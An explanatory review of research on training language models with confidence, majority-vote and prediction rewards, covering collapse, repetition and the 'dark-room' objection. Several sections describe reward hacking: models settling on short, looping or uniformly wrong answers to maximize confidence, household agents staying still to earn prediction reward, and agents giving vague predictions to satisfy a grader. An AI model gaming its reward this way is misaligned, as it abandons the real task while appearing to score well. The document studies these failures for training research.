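
Suppose a model can give only a few answers to a prompt, and training can adjust the probability of each one separately. For an idealized algorithm called the natural policy gradient, Zhang and colleagues derive the update

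π_new(y) = π(y) × exp( η A(y) ) / Z

A(y) is the advantage of answer y, which here is its reward minus the average reward. The number η is the step size, and Z rescales the new probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the reward is the natural logarithm of the answer's own probability, exp(η log π(y)) is π(y) to the power η. The average reward is the same for every answer and disappears into Z, which leaves

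π_new(y) = π(y)^(1+η) / Z

Each update therefore raises every probability to the power 1 + η and rescales. With η = 0.5 and three possible answers, the probabilities change as follows.

| Updates | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.49 bits |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 1.37 bits |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 1.16 bits |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.82 bits |
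| 4 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.44 bits |

The powers multiply, so four updates raise the original probabilities to the power 1.5⁴, or about 5.1. If a frozen copy of the starting model computed the reward instead, each update would add only 0.5 to the power. After four updates the power would be 3, and answer A would have a probability of 0.78. The model would still approach certainty, but more slowly.

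The calculation does not depend on which answer is correct, so if B is right, accuracy falls from 30 percent to 7 percent. B cannot overtake A, because the ranking of the answers never changes. Two answers that start equally likely stay that way in the calculation, but real training draws only a few samples, and the loop amplifies any lead that one answer gains by chance.

He and colleagues tested this on single problems. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each of 25 problems from MATH500, rewarding sequence log probability for 100 rounds. They then checked the answer the model gave when it always picked the most probable next token. In 22 cases this answer stayed right or stayed wrong throughout, and the model became more confident in it. Two answers went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

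### Do the proofs cover real training?

Zhang and colleagues state a proposition about falling entropy for each of three confidence rewards. They rely on an earlier result that a small update lowers entropy if it favors answers that are already probable.

- Maximizing the token-entropy reward is equivalent to minimizing the policy's entropy. This follows from the definition.
- Rewarding self-certainty lowers entropy if every answer has its own adjustable parameter. The update raises options that have more than an equal share of the probability and lowers the rest.
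- Rewarding sequence log probability lowers entropy under the same condition, if the trainer uses the natural policy gradient.

In their experiments, entropy did fall steadily with all three rewards. But the proofs describe something slightly different from the training.

The proof for self-certainty assumes that training adjusts the probabilities in whatever direction increases self-certainty. GRPO instead treats the reward as a fixed number attached to a finished answer. Self-certainty at any one position depends on the whole distribution over next tokens, so the token the model draws can't change the reward there, but it can change what comes next. GRPO therefore reinforces tokens that lead into passages where the model's later predictions are confident. The same is true of the token-entropy reward. Entropy can still fall, but partly because the model writes more predictable text.

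The proof for sequence log probability assumes that more probable answers earn higher rewards, but this can fail when answers differ in length, because the reward is an average per token. Suppose a model gives a one-token answer with probability 0.8 and a 20-token answer with probability 0.2. The short answer has 0.32 bits of surprise per token. The long one has 2.32 bits in total but only 0.12 per token, so it earns the higher reward. Training then moves probability toward the long answer. Entropy rises until the two answers are equally probable, then falls as the model becomes certain of the answer that was originally less probable.

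### The theorem for majority voting

He and colleagues prove a similar result for the majority-vote reward. They consider a trainer who maximizes the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the previous round's model. (This is a moving reference, unlike the frozen reference model.) The best policy for that round multiplies the probability of every response that ends in the majority answer by e^(1/β) and rescales. If p is the total probability of those responses, its new value is

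p_new = p e^(1/β) / ( p e^(1/β) + 1 − p )

With β = 1, a share of 0.40 grows to 0.64, 0.83, 0.93 and 0.97 in four rounds. A real update covers only part of this distance. The theorem says that p nevertheless approaches 1, and that the remaining gap eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor per round, on two assumptions:

- The majority answer stays the same throughout training.
- Every update increases its share. The proof needs slightly more than this, namely that every update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the optimum. Otherwise the share could keep rising and still level off below 1.

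The theorem gives the shrinking factor as e^(−1/β), but this holds only if each update reaches the optimum. With the β of 0.005 that Zhang and colleagues used for their confidence rewards, one such update would multiply the odds of the majority answer by e²⁰⁰. The speed of real training therefore depends on the size of its updates, and the formula gives little information about that size.

To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained on four single problems and drew 1,024 samples per step. The majority answer started with 6.6 to 15.1 percent of the samples, rose to 80 to 91 percent by step 20 and reached 98.5 to 99.8 percent by step 50. It never changed. But in their ordinary training runs, they drew only 8 samples per problem. If a model gives one answer 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent, the second gets more than half of the eight samples about one time in six, so the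 first assumption is less likely to hold in ordinary training than in this test.

### Why can accuracy fall to zero?

Under the theorem, training makes a model converge on its initial majority answer to each problem. Suppose 45 percent of a model's samples are correct, and its majority answer is right on 60 of 100 problems. Training should raise its accuracy to 60 percent and leave it there. The model would settle on wrong answers to the other 40 problems, but training would never turn a right majority answer into a wrong one.

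*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar proposition, that majority voting drives the probability of the most probable response to 1 even if that response is wrong. The paper uses this proposition to explain why performance collapses. It explains why a model stops improving, but not why accuracy falls below that of the original majority vote. In the long training run by Shafayat and colleagues, the model gave the answer 1 to every problem after 1,200 steps. The majority answer must have changed on most of the problems, which violates the theorem's first assumption.

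A model earns the maximum reward if it always gives the same answer to a given problem, whether or not it also gives that answer to every other problem. The reward therefore can't explain why training leads the model to give every problem the same answer.

A likely explanation is that problems share parameters. The theorem treats each problem as if it had its own model, but in a real network an update on one problem also changes the answers to others. He and colleagues observed this when they trained on six problems, one at a time, for which the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong. In each case, the model's answers to two problems it had not trained on went from wrong to right.

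Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains how this kind of sharing could cause a collapse. In the simplest version of the model, each of N problems has two possible answers, + and −. The log-odds of + on problem i are

z_i = u_i + λv

where u_i belongs to that problem alone, v is common to all problems and λ is the strength of the sharing. In a language model, v could be a preference for short answers or for a particular number. Training changes the log-odds at the rate

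(η/N) × F(z_i) + ηλ² × (average of F over all problems)

F is the average push that a majority vote gives to one problem. With three samples per vote, F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of +. The first term has a factor of 1/N because training adjusts u_i only on visits to problem i, which are one in N, but adjusts v on every visit.

If the model gives + a probability of 60 percent on half the problems and 40 percent on the other half, the pushes are +0.048 and −0.048, which cancel. If sampling noise then moves v slightly, so that the probabilities become roughly 65 and 45 percent, the pushes become +0.068 and −0.025, and their sum moves v further in the same direction. But if the probabilities start at 90 and 10 percent and noise moves them to 92 and 12, the pushes are +0.062 and −0.080, and v moves back. The pushes switch from amplifying the noise to correcting it when the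 probability of the preferred answer reaches about 79 percent.

As the model becomes confident in a problem's own answer, that problem stops amplifying the shared shift, but this takes longer when there are more problems. The shift itself grows at the same rate however many problems there are. So above a critical number of problems, the shift grows too fast for this to stop it, and the model ends up giving every problem the same answer. When answers are whole numbers, as in many mathematics contests, that answer is wrong for almost all of the problems.

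In Ding's simulations, the initial majority answer was right on 80 percent of problems. With λ = 0.1 and a starting confidence of 62 percent, the threshold was about 536 problems. Accuracy stayed near its initial level below this threshold, but above it the reward went to 1 and accuracy fell to chance. The threshold depends on λ, whose value Ding chose, and doubling λ would reduce the threshold to less than a quarter of its original value. Its closeness to the 512 problems with which He and colleagues' language models collapsed therefore means little.

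Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, to judge whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. After a short period of training with correct answers, the network continued training on majority votes alone. It often collapsed to a single answer, and more often when there were more training problems. Ding then changed the network so that it swaps the two halves of the input and subtracts the resulting output from the original one. The subtraction cancels any shift common to all inputs, and this network never collapsed. When Ding added a shared shift back, the network collapsed again, in nearly every run if the shift was strong enough.

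This is good evidence that a shared direction can cause the collapse. The theory is less good at predicting when collapse will happen. Predictions based on the network before training were right about 71 percent of the time, no more often than a rule that always predicts collapse. The theory erred by predicting collapse too rarely. One network that it predicted would be safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

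The evidence for language models is more limited but consistent with this. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 64 multiple-choice questions with ten options each. The questions shared one small set of adjustable parameters, and the model came to choose the same letter for most of them. Ding's account makes it plausible that 64 questions were enough, since a preference for one letter affects every question in the same way.

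The account also fits two results from Shafayat and colleagues. Their model did not collapse within three passes over the third of the DAPO problems where its samples agreed most, which are the problems where it starts out confident. Training also remained stable when they took the majority answers once, from the original model, and rewarded agreement with those. The model then gets no reward for shifting toward answering 1 on a problem whose stored answer is 12, whereas a majority answer recomputed during training can shift with the model.

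But fixing the votes doesn't always protect the model. He and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 1,024 problems, recorded the votes and made 1,024 updates without drawing new samples. The majority-vote reward reached 1.0, and accuracy on three contests fell to zero. They take this as confirmation that training can reach the optimum in their theory, but the theory doesn't imply that accuracy will fall to zero. The test was extreme, since the last updates used answers from a much earlier version of the model. Still, it shows that heavy training on a model's own votes can destroy its performance on other problems even when the votes stay the same.

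### Short answers and repetition

The reward formula affects what a collapsed model writes. For the five rewards that He and colleagues compared, the failures mostly match the easiest way to raise each one.

| Reward | Cheapest way to raise it | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | Write fewer tokens | Very short answers |
| Sequence log probability, per token | Add tokens that are almost certain | Repetition |
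| Token entropy, per token | Add passages that are easy to predict | Repetition |
| Self-certainty | Rule out unlikely tokens | Slow decline |
| Majority vote | Agree on a final answer | Slow decline |

Every additional token lowers the probability of the whole answer. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a 100-token answer about 0.00003. A three-token guess in which each token is a coin toss has a probability of 0.125, so it earns a reward thousands of times larger than a careful 100-token solution does.

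Dividing total surprise by length removes the penalty on longer answers, but it lets the model raise its reward by adding predictable text. Take a 100-token solution with an average surprise of 0.5 bits per token. If the model then repeats a sentence for 300 tokens, at 0.01 bits each, the average falls by almost three quarters, to 0.13 bits. The reward improves although the mathematics is exactly the same.

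A short answer can also have a low average if the model is nearly certain of each token. This may be why Zhang and colleagues, who also averaged over length, saw answers suddenly become much shorter when training broke down. The formula makes some failures more likely but does not determine which one a particular model reaches first.

He and colleagues suggest that self-certainty is a gentler reward because it pushes each distribution away from uniform without directly rewarding the most probable token. They also exclude it from their general argument about sharpening, because that argument requires more probable answers to always receive higher rewards, which self-certainty does not guarantee.

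Padding an answer with predictable text doesn't increase the majority-vote reward. The damage from this reward may also be more confined to the final answer. *Co-rewarding* (2025) tested models on programming and general knowledge before and after they collapsed in mathematics training. Models trained on entropy or self-certainty became repetitive on these tests too and did worse, while those trained on majority votes did about as well as before. The paper suggests that the majority-vote models had learned to put a fixed wrong answer in the answer box, which the other tests don't use. But the model that Shafayat and colleagues trained for 1,200 steps wrote incoherent text around its boxed 1, so the damage can spread if training continues.

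### The most probable text is often poor

Confidence rewards do harm partly because a model's most probable texts are often not its best, which researchers knew well before 2025. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) searched for the most probable translation of each sentence under a neural translation model. For more than half of the sentences, that translation was empty. Around the same time, Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to a related problem in text generation, where searching for high-probability text often produces bland and repetitive results.

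A biased coin shows how this can happen even with a perfect model. If heads comes up 60 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. A typical sequence has about 60 heads, because there are vastly more such sequences, even though any one of them is less probable than 100 heads. Likewise, most sentences in ordinary writing contain some surprise, and a text with almost none is unusual. Length also favors the empty translation. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.7 each have a joint probability of 0.0008, so an empty translation with a probability of 0.001 is more probable than the full one.

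Sampling at low *temperature* has much the same effect as sharpening. At temperature T, the program raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results before it draws a token. This is the same operation as the idealized update, applied to tokens instead of whole answers. The four updates in the first table correspond to a temperature of about 0.2. At temperature zero, the program always picks the most probable token.

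Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested models that write out long chains of reasoning. They counted a response as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times. On AIME problems at low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs looped in 76 percent of responses, and a 32-billion-parameter version looped in 37 percent. Another small model looped in 30 percent, while the larger model it was trained to imitate looped in 4 percent. Looping was less common at higher temperatures and, for most models, more common on harder problems.

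One of their explanations concerns choices where making progress is hard and going back is easy. They trained a small Transformer to navigate a maze-like graph with five branches, only one of which leads to the goal. In the training examples, the traveler takes the right branch 70 percent of the time and returns to the start 30 percent of the time. A model that can't tell the branches apart gives each one a probability of 14 percent. Returning to the start is then the most probable single action, even though the five branches together have a probability of 70 percent. At temperature zero, the trained network reached the goal only 5.5 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for choosing a branch at random.

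Sharpening would have the same effect. If the five branches have a probability of 0.14 each and going back has 0.30, four idealized updates with η = 0.5 raise the probability of going back to about 0.90. If a model splits its probability among many ways to continue a proof, and restating the last step is more likely than any one of them, sharpening could make the model repeat itself in the same way.

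Once a loop begins, it strengthens itself. Pipis and colleagues found that a model's probabilities look fairly normal at the start of a loop, but the model becomes more confident with every repetition. In the graph task, this happened even when only one training example in a thousand contained an endless loop. The network behaved normally at first, but after it had gone back a few times, its probability of going back again climbed toward 1.

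*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) measured the same change with 700 problems chosen to provoke loops, such as long divisions and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Loop rates ranged from about 5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, two leading models of 2025, to 62 percent for a small open model. Loops of repeated sentences tended to follow a burst of words like "but" and "wait", when the model could neither solve the problem nor stop, so it was quite uncertain just before the loop. As the loop began, the entropy of its next-token distribution fell toward zero, and its internal activations became nearly identical from one repetition to the next. Under the token-entropy reward, each further repetition would bring the average closer to the maximum.

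## What happens to language-model agents rewarded for correct predictions?

In the experiments on confidence rewards, the model answered a question and took no further action. A language model can also work as an agent, issuing a command, reading the result and issuing the next command. Such an agent is closer to the one in the dark-room objection, because its actions affect what it observes. At first, agents often succeed too rarely to learn much from a reward for success, so some researchers also reward them for predicting the next observation. They hope the agent will learn how its surroundings work and use that knowledge in the task.

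Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, rewarded a language-model agent for correct predictions and found that this made the agent unable to do anything else.

### The agent and its reward

Most of the experiments use ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as putting a knife on a side table. The agent types commands like "go to countertop 1" and reads what it finds there. It gets a reward of 10 if it completes the task within 50 steps and 0 if it doesn't. In WebShop, a simulated online store, the agent has 15 steps to buy a product that fits a request, and its reward is between 0 and 1 depending on how well the product matches.

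At every step, the agent also writes a short prediction block. In it, the agent states where it will be next, whether it will see any objects, and what state the container in front of it will be in. A program compares the block with the actual next observation and gives it an accuracy Φ between 0 and 1. The agent's reward is the change in accuracy since the previous step, multiplied by a weight λ:

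r_t = λ ( Φ_t − Φ_(t−1) ), with λ = 0.1

If accuracy rises from 0.4 to 0.9, the agent earns 0.05, and if it then falls back to 0.4, the agent loses 0.05. The total over a whole attempt therefore depends only on the difference between the first and last accuracy. It can never exceed 0.1, a hundredth of the reward for success in ALFWorld, so the prediction reward looks harmless.

But the training algorithm treats each step as a separate example with its own reward. When the agent chooses a command, its previous accuracy is already fixed, so it can raise the current reward only by predicting the next observation more accurately. It can do that by learning more about the house or by choosing a command with an obvious result.

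Wang trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion (1.7B), 4B and 8B parameters, using GRPO and a small penalty for departing from the reference model. The study lists 74 training runs, three of them unfinished. Wang preregistered predictions about the results by publishing a digital fingerprint of each one before the runs it covered had finished.

### The collapse

In ALFWorld, all three models ended up always predicting correctly, but they never completed a task, and every episode ran to the 50-step limit.

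| Model | Best early success rate | First evaluation with no successes | Final success rate without the prediction reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | no early gain | step 30 | 17.9% |
| 4B | 34.4% at step 25 | step 85 | 42.9% |
| 8B | 40.6% at step 20 | step 65 | 45.0% |

The two larger models at first improved faster than under ordinary training, but neither reached the level that ordinary training eventually did. Wang had predicted that the largest model would take longest to collapse. The largest, the 4B model, did, and Wang suggested that there was a race between learning the task and learning to be predictable. The order in which the models collapsed may be due to chance, though, since a second 4B run reached zero at about step 55.

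Wang replayed 12 episodes with the collapsed 1.7B model and 12 with a healthy one. The collapsed model visited an average of 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for the healthy model, and repeated its previous action 93 percent of the time. But only 0.5 percent of its commands were invalid, compared with 17.3 percent for the healthy model, so someone who checked only its formatting would have thought it had improved.

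Wang tried three ways to rescue a collapsed model:

- The 1.7B model trained for another 120 steps with the same reward.
- A 4B model trained with a prediction reward that shrank gradually to zero. It collapsed on the way, and about 30 further steps with almost no prediction reward did not help.
- A second 4B model, which had already spent 70 steps in the collapsed state, trained for 50 more steps without the division by the standard deviation, the change that prevents collapse when made at the start. It failed every task in all 11 evaluations.

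After the collapse, the entropy of the models' output recovered, but their behavior did not. A likely reason is that a model that always fails gets the same task reward for every attempt, so GRPO has no successes to reinforce. Removing the prediction reward earlier, during the initial gains, prevented collapse, and that run finished at 40.1 percent.

Wang combined three warning signs of collapse: falling entropy, prediction accuracy of at least 95 percent, and episodes close to the maximum length. A rule requiring all three detected three further collapses 13 to 73 steps in advance, with at most one false alarm among 11 healthy runs. Low entropy alone was an unreliable warning sign because it also occurred in models that were about to improve.

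### Why a tiny reward took over

GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. Suppose four attempts at a task all fail and differ only in their prediction scores.

| Prediction score | Reward at weight 0.1 | Reward at weight 0.01 | Advantage at either weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.002 | −1.34 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.004 | −0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.006 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.008 | 1.34 |

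Reducing the weight shrinks the rewards and their standard deviation by the same factor, so the advantages don't change. Without division by the standard deviation, they would range from −0.03 to 0.03 at the higher weight and from −0.003 to 0.003 at the lower one. If the fourth attempt had succeeded and earned another 10, the advantages at the higher weight would be −0.58, −0.58, −0.57 and 1.73, and differences in prediction would hardly affect them. The prediction reward therefore largely determines the advantages only when the attempts do about equally well at the task, such as when they all fail.

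The actual calculation pools every step of the four attempts, up to 200 steps, which allows even larger advantages. If accuracy rose at one step and stayed the same at the other 199, that step would have an advantage of about 14. In groups where every attempt failed, Wang measured advantages between 5 and 9 in size, positive or negative. With weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the largest advantages were 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, and all three runs collapsed.

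*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes the same problem in training on open-ended tasks with graded rewards. In that setting, removing the division led to faster improvement and higher peak rewards.

In ALFWorld the effect reinforces itself, because groups in which every attempt fails push the agent toward predictable actions, which lead to fewer successes and so to more such groups. In a run with eight attempts per group, the share of groups without a success rose from between 0.5 and 0.6 to 1.00 and stayed there. Larger groups did not reliably prevent this, although they should be less likely to fail completely. Models with groups of 4, 8 and 16 first reached zero success at steps 85, 135 and 80.

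### The decisive controls

Wang then removed one component at a time. The table shows the results for the 4B model in ALFWorld. The first column of results averages the last six evaluations during training, and the second comes from a larger test of 140 games after training.

| Training | Late in training | 140-game test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| With prediction reward | 1.0% | 0.7% |
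| With prediction reward, no division | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| No prediction reward, no division | 52.6% | 57.9% |
| With prediction reward, all-failed groups dropped | 39.6% | 40.7% |
| With random noise as the extra reward | 23.4% | – |

Removing the division prevented the collapse completely. But the model did just as well with neither the division nor the prediction reward, so predicting observations had not helped it. Dropping the groups in which every attempt failed also prevented the collapse, but this discarded between 23 and 77 percent of the training examples at each step.

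The noise varied as much as the prediction reward, but the agent could not influence it. The success rate halved but never fell to zero and stayed there. Amplifying an irrelevant reward is therefore harmful in itself, but complete collapse seems to require a reward that the agent can raise through its own behavior.

A reward that the agent can influence doesn't always cause a collapse. Wang tried two such rewards, one for rises in accuracy, with no penalty for falls, and one for recalling information correctly. Neither caused a collapse, though the first reduced success to 28.1 percent. Wang suggests that a collapse may also require some useless behavior that maximizes the reward, such as a perfectly predictable loop, but did not test this.

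Comparing algorithms gave similar evidence. With the same prediction reward, training did not collapse under PPO, RLOO or REINFORCE++, which don't divide by the standard deviation within a group, but it did under GiGPO, which keeps that division and adds smaller groups.

In WebShop, the prediction reward reduced success from 60.4 to 1.0 percent in a small store with 1,000 products and from 29.2 to 0.5 percent in a store with 1.18 million. The agent in the small store never began to improve, while the one in the large store matched ordinary training for about 60 steps before it declined. Removing the division in the small store restored success to 59.4 percent. All 11 runs that kept the prediction reward and the division throughout, with no other safeguard, collapsed, including the WebShop runs.

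The explanation is less complete for WebShop, where attempts earn partial scores that are rarely all zero. Wang argues that differences in prediction can still outweigh differences in these scores, but did not record how much each contributed.

### Prediction as an auxiliary loss

A trainer can also teach prediction without rewarding it. After each step, the program knows what the prediction block should have contained. The trainer can treat that correct block as a piece of text to learn and add its surprise to the quantity that training minimizes:

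total loss = GRPO loss + β × ( −log probability of the correct block )

Here β is a weight, which Wang set at 0.1. This *auxiliary loss* makes the correct prediction more probable but doesn't reward the preceding command for having a predictable result, so the agent has no direct incentive to seek out predictable situations. GRPO's division also doesn't rescale β.

Several recent methods use such a loss. *ECHO* (2026) trains agents to predict the text that a computer terminal returns, and *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) adds a similar loss for other agent tasks. *Model What Matters* (2026) limits the predictions to feedback that is useful for later decisions. All three are meant to improve the agent's actions by helping it understand their consequences.

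In Wang's experiments, the auxiliary loss improved the 4B model, but training it to predict nonsense also improved it. These results are from the 140-game test, for runs with the same random seed.

| Text added to training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 42.9% |
| None, but twice as many passes over the data | 48.6% |
| Correct prediction blocks | 68.6% |
| Correct blocks, shuffled between steps | 81.4% |
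| Random words in the format of a prediction block | 87.1% |
| Random words without the format | 67.9% |

The shuffled blocks and random words are placebos, because they can't teach the agent what its next command will do. Agents trained on them did about as well as, or better than, the agent that learned correct predictions. Random changes to the model's parameters did not have this effect, so the model apparently has to learn some definite text. Wang concludes that the auxiliary loss works as a *regularizer*, which steadies training regardless of its content.

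It is still unclear what the auxiliary loss stabilizes. Removing the division from ordinary GRPO raised the success rate to 57.9 percent with no extra text, so the auxiliary loss may partly offset a problem that the division causes. Wang did not test the auxiliary loss with the division removed.

*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) found much the same in two text environments. When the researchers replaced the true next observations with mismatched ones, the agents predicted 15.3 to 61.6 percent less accurately but kept much of their improvement at the task. Trained agents considered more possible actions and got stuck in loops less often. Even a random reward increased the range of tasks that an agent could solve at least once in 64 attempts. Researchers therefore need a placebo comparison before they credit an agent's improvement to its knowledge of the world.

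The auxiliary loss was less safe for the 8B model. With correct prediction blocks at full weight, three runs that differed only in their random seed had very different results:

- One collapsed within 20 steps and never succeeded again. Its responses shrank from 179 tokens per step to 36.
- One failed every task for three evaluations in a row, then recovered and reached 85.0 percent in the final test, compared with 45.0 percent for ordinary training.
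- One was ahead of all the other 8B runs at 71.9 percent by step 40 and had fallen to zero by about step 85.

Two related runs did not collapse. One used shuffled blocks and reached 79.3 percent in the test, and the other used correct blocks at half the weight and reached 65.1 percent late in training. Wang takes this as a sign that the danger comes from correct predictions at full weight. But if every run with an auxiliary loss had a two-in-three chance of collapsing, both of these would still avoid collapse about one time in nine. The runs that did collapse show that changing a reward into a loss doesn't guarantee safety. They involved no amplified prediction reward, so their collapse needs another explanation.

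### How strong is the evidence?

One independent researcher did the whole study using one family of models and one kind of prediction block, and ran most variants only once. Training used a quarter of the usual budget for ALFWorld. Wang cites published success rates of 73 to 83 percent for ordinary GRPO with larger budgets and different models. An agent that succeeds more often has fewer groups in which every attempt fails, so the prediction reward might do less damage in a longer run if the agent got through the early stages without collapsing.

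These weaknesses matter less for the collapse than for the smaller differences. All 11 runs ended at or near zero, while ordinary training reached about 18 to 60 percent, depending on the model and environment. The random seed doesn't explain that gap, and the arithmetic behind the collapse applies to any model trained this way. The preregistration also adds some credibility, since Wang reports several failed predictions, including the one about model size.

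The benefit of the auxiliary loss is much less certain. For the 4B model with correct blocks, it was 25.7 percentage points with one seed, 17.2 with another and 3.5 with the third. The average gain fell from 15.4 to 7.9 points when the agents played in unfamiliar rooms. In the small WebShop store, one run finished 3 points above ordinary training and another 14 points below. The comparisons with placebos are uncertain too, because the 87.1 percent for random words comes from a single run. They support the claim that correct content isn't necessary, but not the claim that nonsense works better than correct content.

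Wang's results also include a possible exception to the rule that prediction rewards don't help. In HiddenRule-Gym, an artificial world of rooms and devices with hidden rules, a 1.7B model trained with a prediction reward and no division succeeded 34.3 percent of the time, compared with 10.7 percent for ordinary GRPO. Because the training differed in both ways, the missing division may account for part of the gain.

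### When prediction rewards help

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) reports a clearer success in ALFWorld with a method called RWML. Its developers recorded what happened when the model acted. They then gave the model a situation and an action from these recordings and rewarded it if its description of the result was close enough in meaning to the real result. They used GRPO with its division by the standard deviation.

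| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Success in ALFWorld |
|---|---|
| None | 13.0% |
| Reward for correct format only | 15.1% |
| RWML | 32.6% |
| Reward for completing tasks | 81.0% |
| RWML, then reward for completing tasks | 87.9% |

The order of training probably explains why RWML avoids Wang's problem. While the model learns to predict, the recordings determine the action, so it can't make the next observation easier to predict by staying in one place. This stage also has no task reward for the prediction reward to overwhelm. The prediction reward is no longer used when the model later learns to complete tasks.

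The model learned to predict. Human judges, who didn't know which model had written each prediction, accepted 11 percent before training and 67 percent afterward. The evidence that this knowledge caused the better performance is weaker. The run that rewarded format used the same data, but GRPO stops changing a model once all its answers have the correct format, because they then earn equal rewards, so that run may have involved very little training. A run with mismatched observations would have been a better test.

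RWML could also fail badly. Its developers normally remove most of the easily predicted examples. Without this filter, success fell to 2.9 percent, well below the untrained model. They attribute this to the recordings, where 43.2 percent of the model's actions were invalid, and the large drop disappeared when they used recordings without invalid actions. In another version, a larger language model graded the predictions, and success fell to 3.6 percent when the grader could award partial marks. In one example, a grader gave full marks to a prediction that the next observation would describe the contents of the countertop, which was true but did not identify what was on it.

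Using a loss instead of a reward was no safer here. When the developers trained the same model to reproduce the recorded observations word for word, its success rate fell to 2.8 percent, which they attribute to the emphasis on exact wording over meaning. Wang's auxiliary loss was used alongside a task reward, but this training had none. The model recovered most of its lost performance once it trained on completing tasks.

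*VAGEN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; a different Wang) trained an image-reading model to play puzzles, navigate rooms and control a simulated robot arm. As in the ALFWorld study, the model chose its own actions while earning a prediction reward. At each turn it described what it saw and predicted what would come next, and it earned rewards for accuracy as well as for completing the task. Its average score over five kinds of task rose from 0.76 to 0.82, with the largest gain in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, from 0.61 to 0.79.

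Part of this gain came from a second change, which assigned credit to individual turns more precisely, but during training the prediction reward also improved results without it. Wang and colleagues used PPO, which estimates advantages with a separate learned model and, in the form they describe, doesn't divide them by a group's standard deviation. Their success is consistent with the ALFWorld study, in which an agent trained with PPO also avoided collapse. Wang and colleagues still saw some reward hacking, as agents learned to give descriptions general enough to satisfy the grader in many situations.

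*WMLLM* (2026) combines GRPO with a reward based on prediction error to train agents that search for solutions to optimization problems. The agent must predict how well a proposed solution will work before trying it, so it could in principle get more reward by proposing solutions whose results it can already predict.

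## Does the dark-room objection predict these failures?

A model that repeats itself looks like an agent in a dark room, but many training failures end in repetition, so the resemblance alone is weak evidence. *The Problems with Prediction* treats the dark-room problem as a cluster of related concerns, and the objection is easier to test when divided similarly. If the objection explains the collapses, five predictions should hold.

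| Prediction | Models rewarded for confidence | Agents rewarded for correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Some useless behavior earns the highest possible reward | True, but useful behavior can earn just as much | True only of the prediction reward taken alone |
| Training leads to that behavior | Often true | True if the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation |
| The reward keeps rising while performance falls | True | False, although prediction accuracy rises |
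| The agent does not leave by itself | Probably true | True, but not for the reason the objection gives |
| Disturbance from outside prevents the collapse | False, if new problems count as disturbance | Untested |

### Testing the predictions

In the two-room example, the agent could avoid surprise altogether only in the dark room. A model rewarded for confidence can earn the maximum reward with any answers, right or wrong, as long as it is certain of them. A model that answers every problem correctly with complete certainty earns the same reward as one that always answers 1. With 100 problems and 1,000 possible answers to each, there are 10³⁰⁰ ways to settle on one answer per problem. All of them earn the full majority-vote reward, but only one gets every problem right.

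The dark room was a bad choice for Wang's household agent even by the agent's own rewards. At its early best, the 4B model earned an average of about 3.4 points per attempt from completing tasks, and it gave that up for a prediction reward of at most 0.1.

The objection concerns an agent that *only* minimizes surprise, so this counts against it less than it seems to. In groups where every attempt failed, prediction largely determined the advantages, so Wang's algorithm accidentally trained the agent almost as if it had no task except to minimize surprise.

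Training may not find a useless optimum even if one exists. The agent in the two-room example knows both rooms and picks the better one, whereas a language model changes by small steps from wherever it starts. Models trained on a few dozen problems never reached the useless behavior, and neither did household agents trained without the division, even though they had the same prediction reward. The objection identifies a danger, but it can't be used to predict whether a particular training run will fail this way.

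Of the objection's predictions, the third fits confidence rewards most clearly. In the runs by He and colleagues, the majority-vote reward kept rising as accuracy fell. The household agent is different because its reward depended on *changes* in accuracy. Once it reached the most predictable place it could find, all its predictions were correct, so accuracy could not change and the prediction reward was zero at every step.

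According to the dark-room objection, an agent stays in the dark because anything else would be more surprising, so it should leave once it no longer has a reason to avoid surprise. But Wang's collapsed agents stayed collapsed even when the prediction reward had shrunk to almost nothing, probably because an agent that always fails has no successes to learn from. One larger agent recovered unaided from a similar state, but it had trained with an auxiliary loss and no prediction reward.

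A model rewarded for majority votes can get stuck in much the same way, since GRPO changes nothing when all the answers to a problem agree. The model that Shafayat and colleagues trained had not recovered by step 1,200, but that run used the same reward throughout, so we can't tell whether the model would have recovered under a different reward.

The last prediction comes from the game-playing agents of Berseth and colleagues, which stayed active because blocks kept falling and fireballs kept coming. The nearest equivalent for a language model is a steady supply of new problems, so large training sets should protect against collapse. Instead, the models trained on large sets were the ones that collapsed. A falling block raises the agent's surprise whatever the agent does, but a new problem does not raise the surprise of a model that answers 1 every time.

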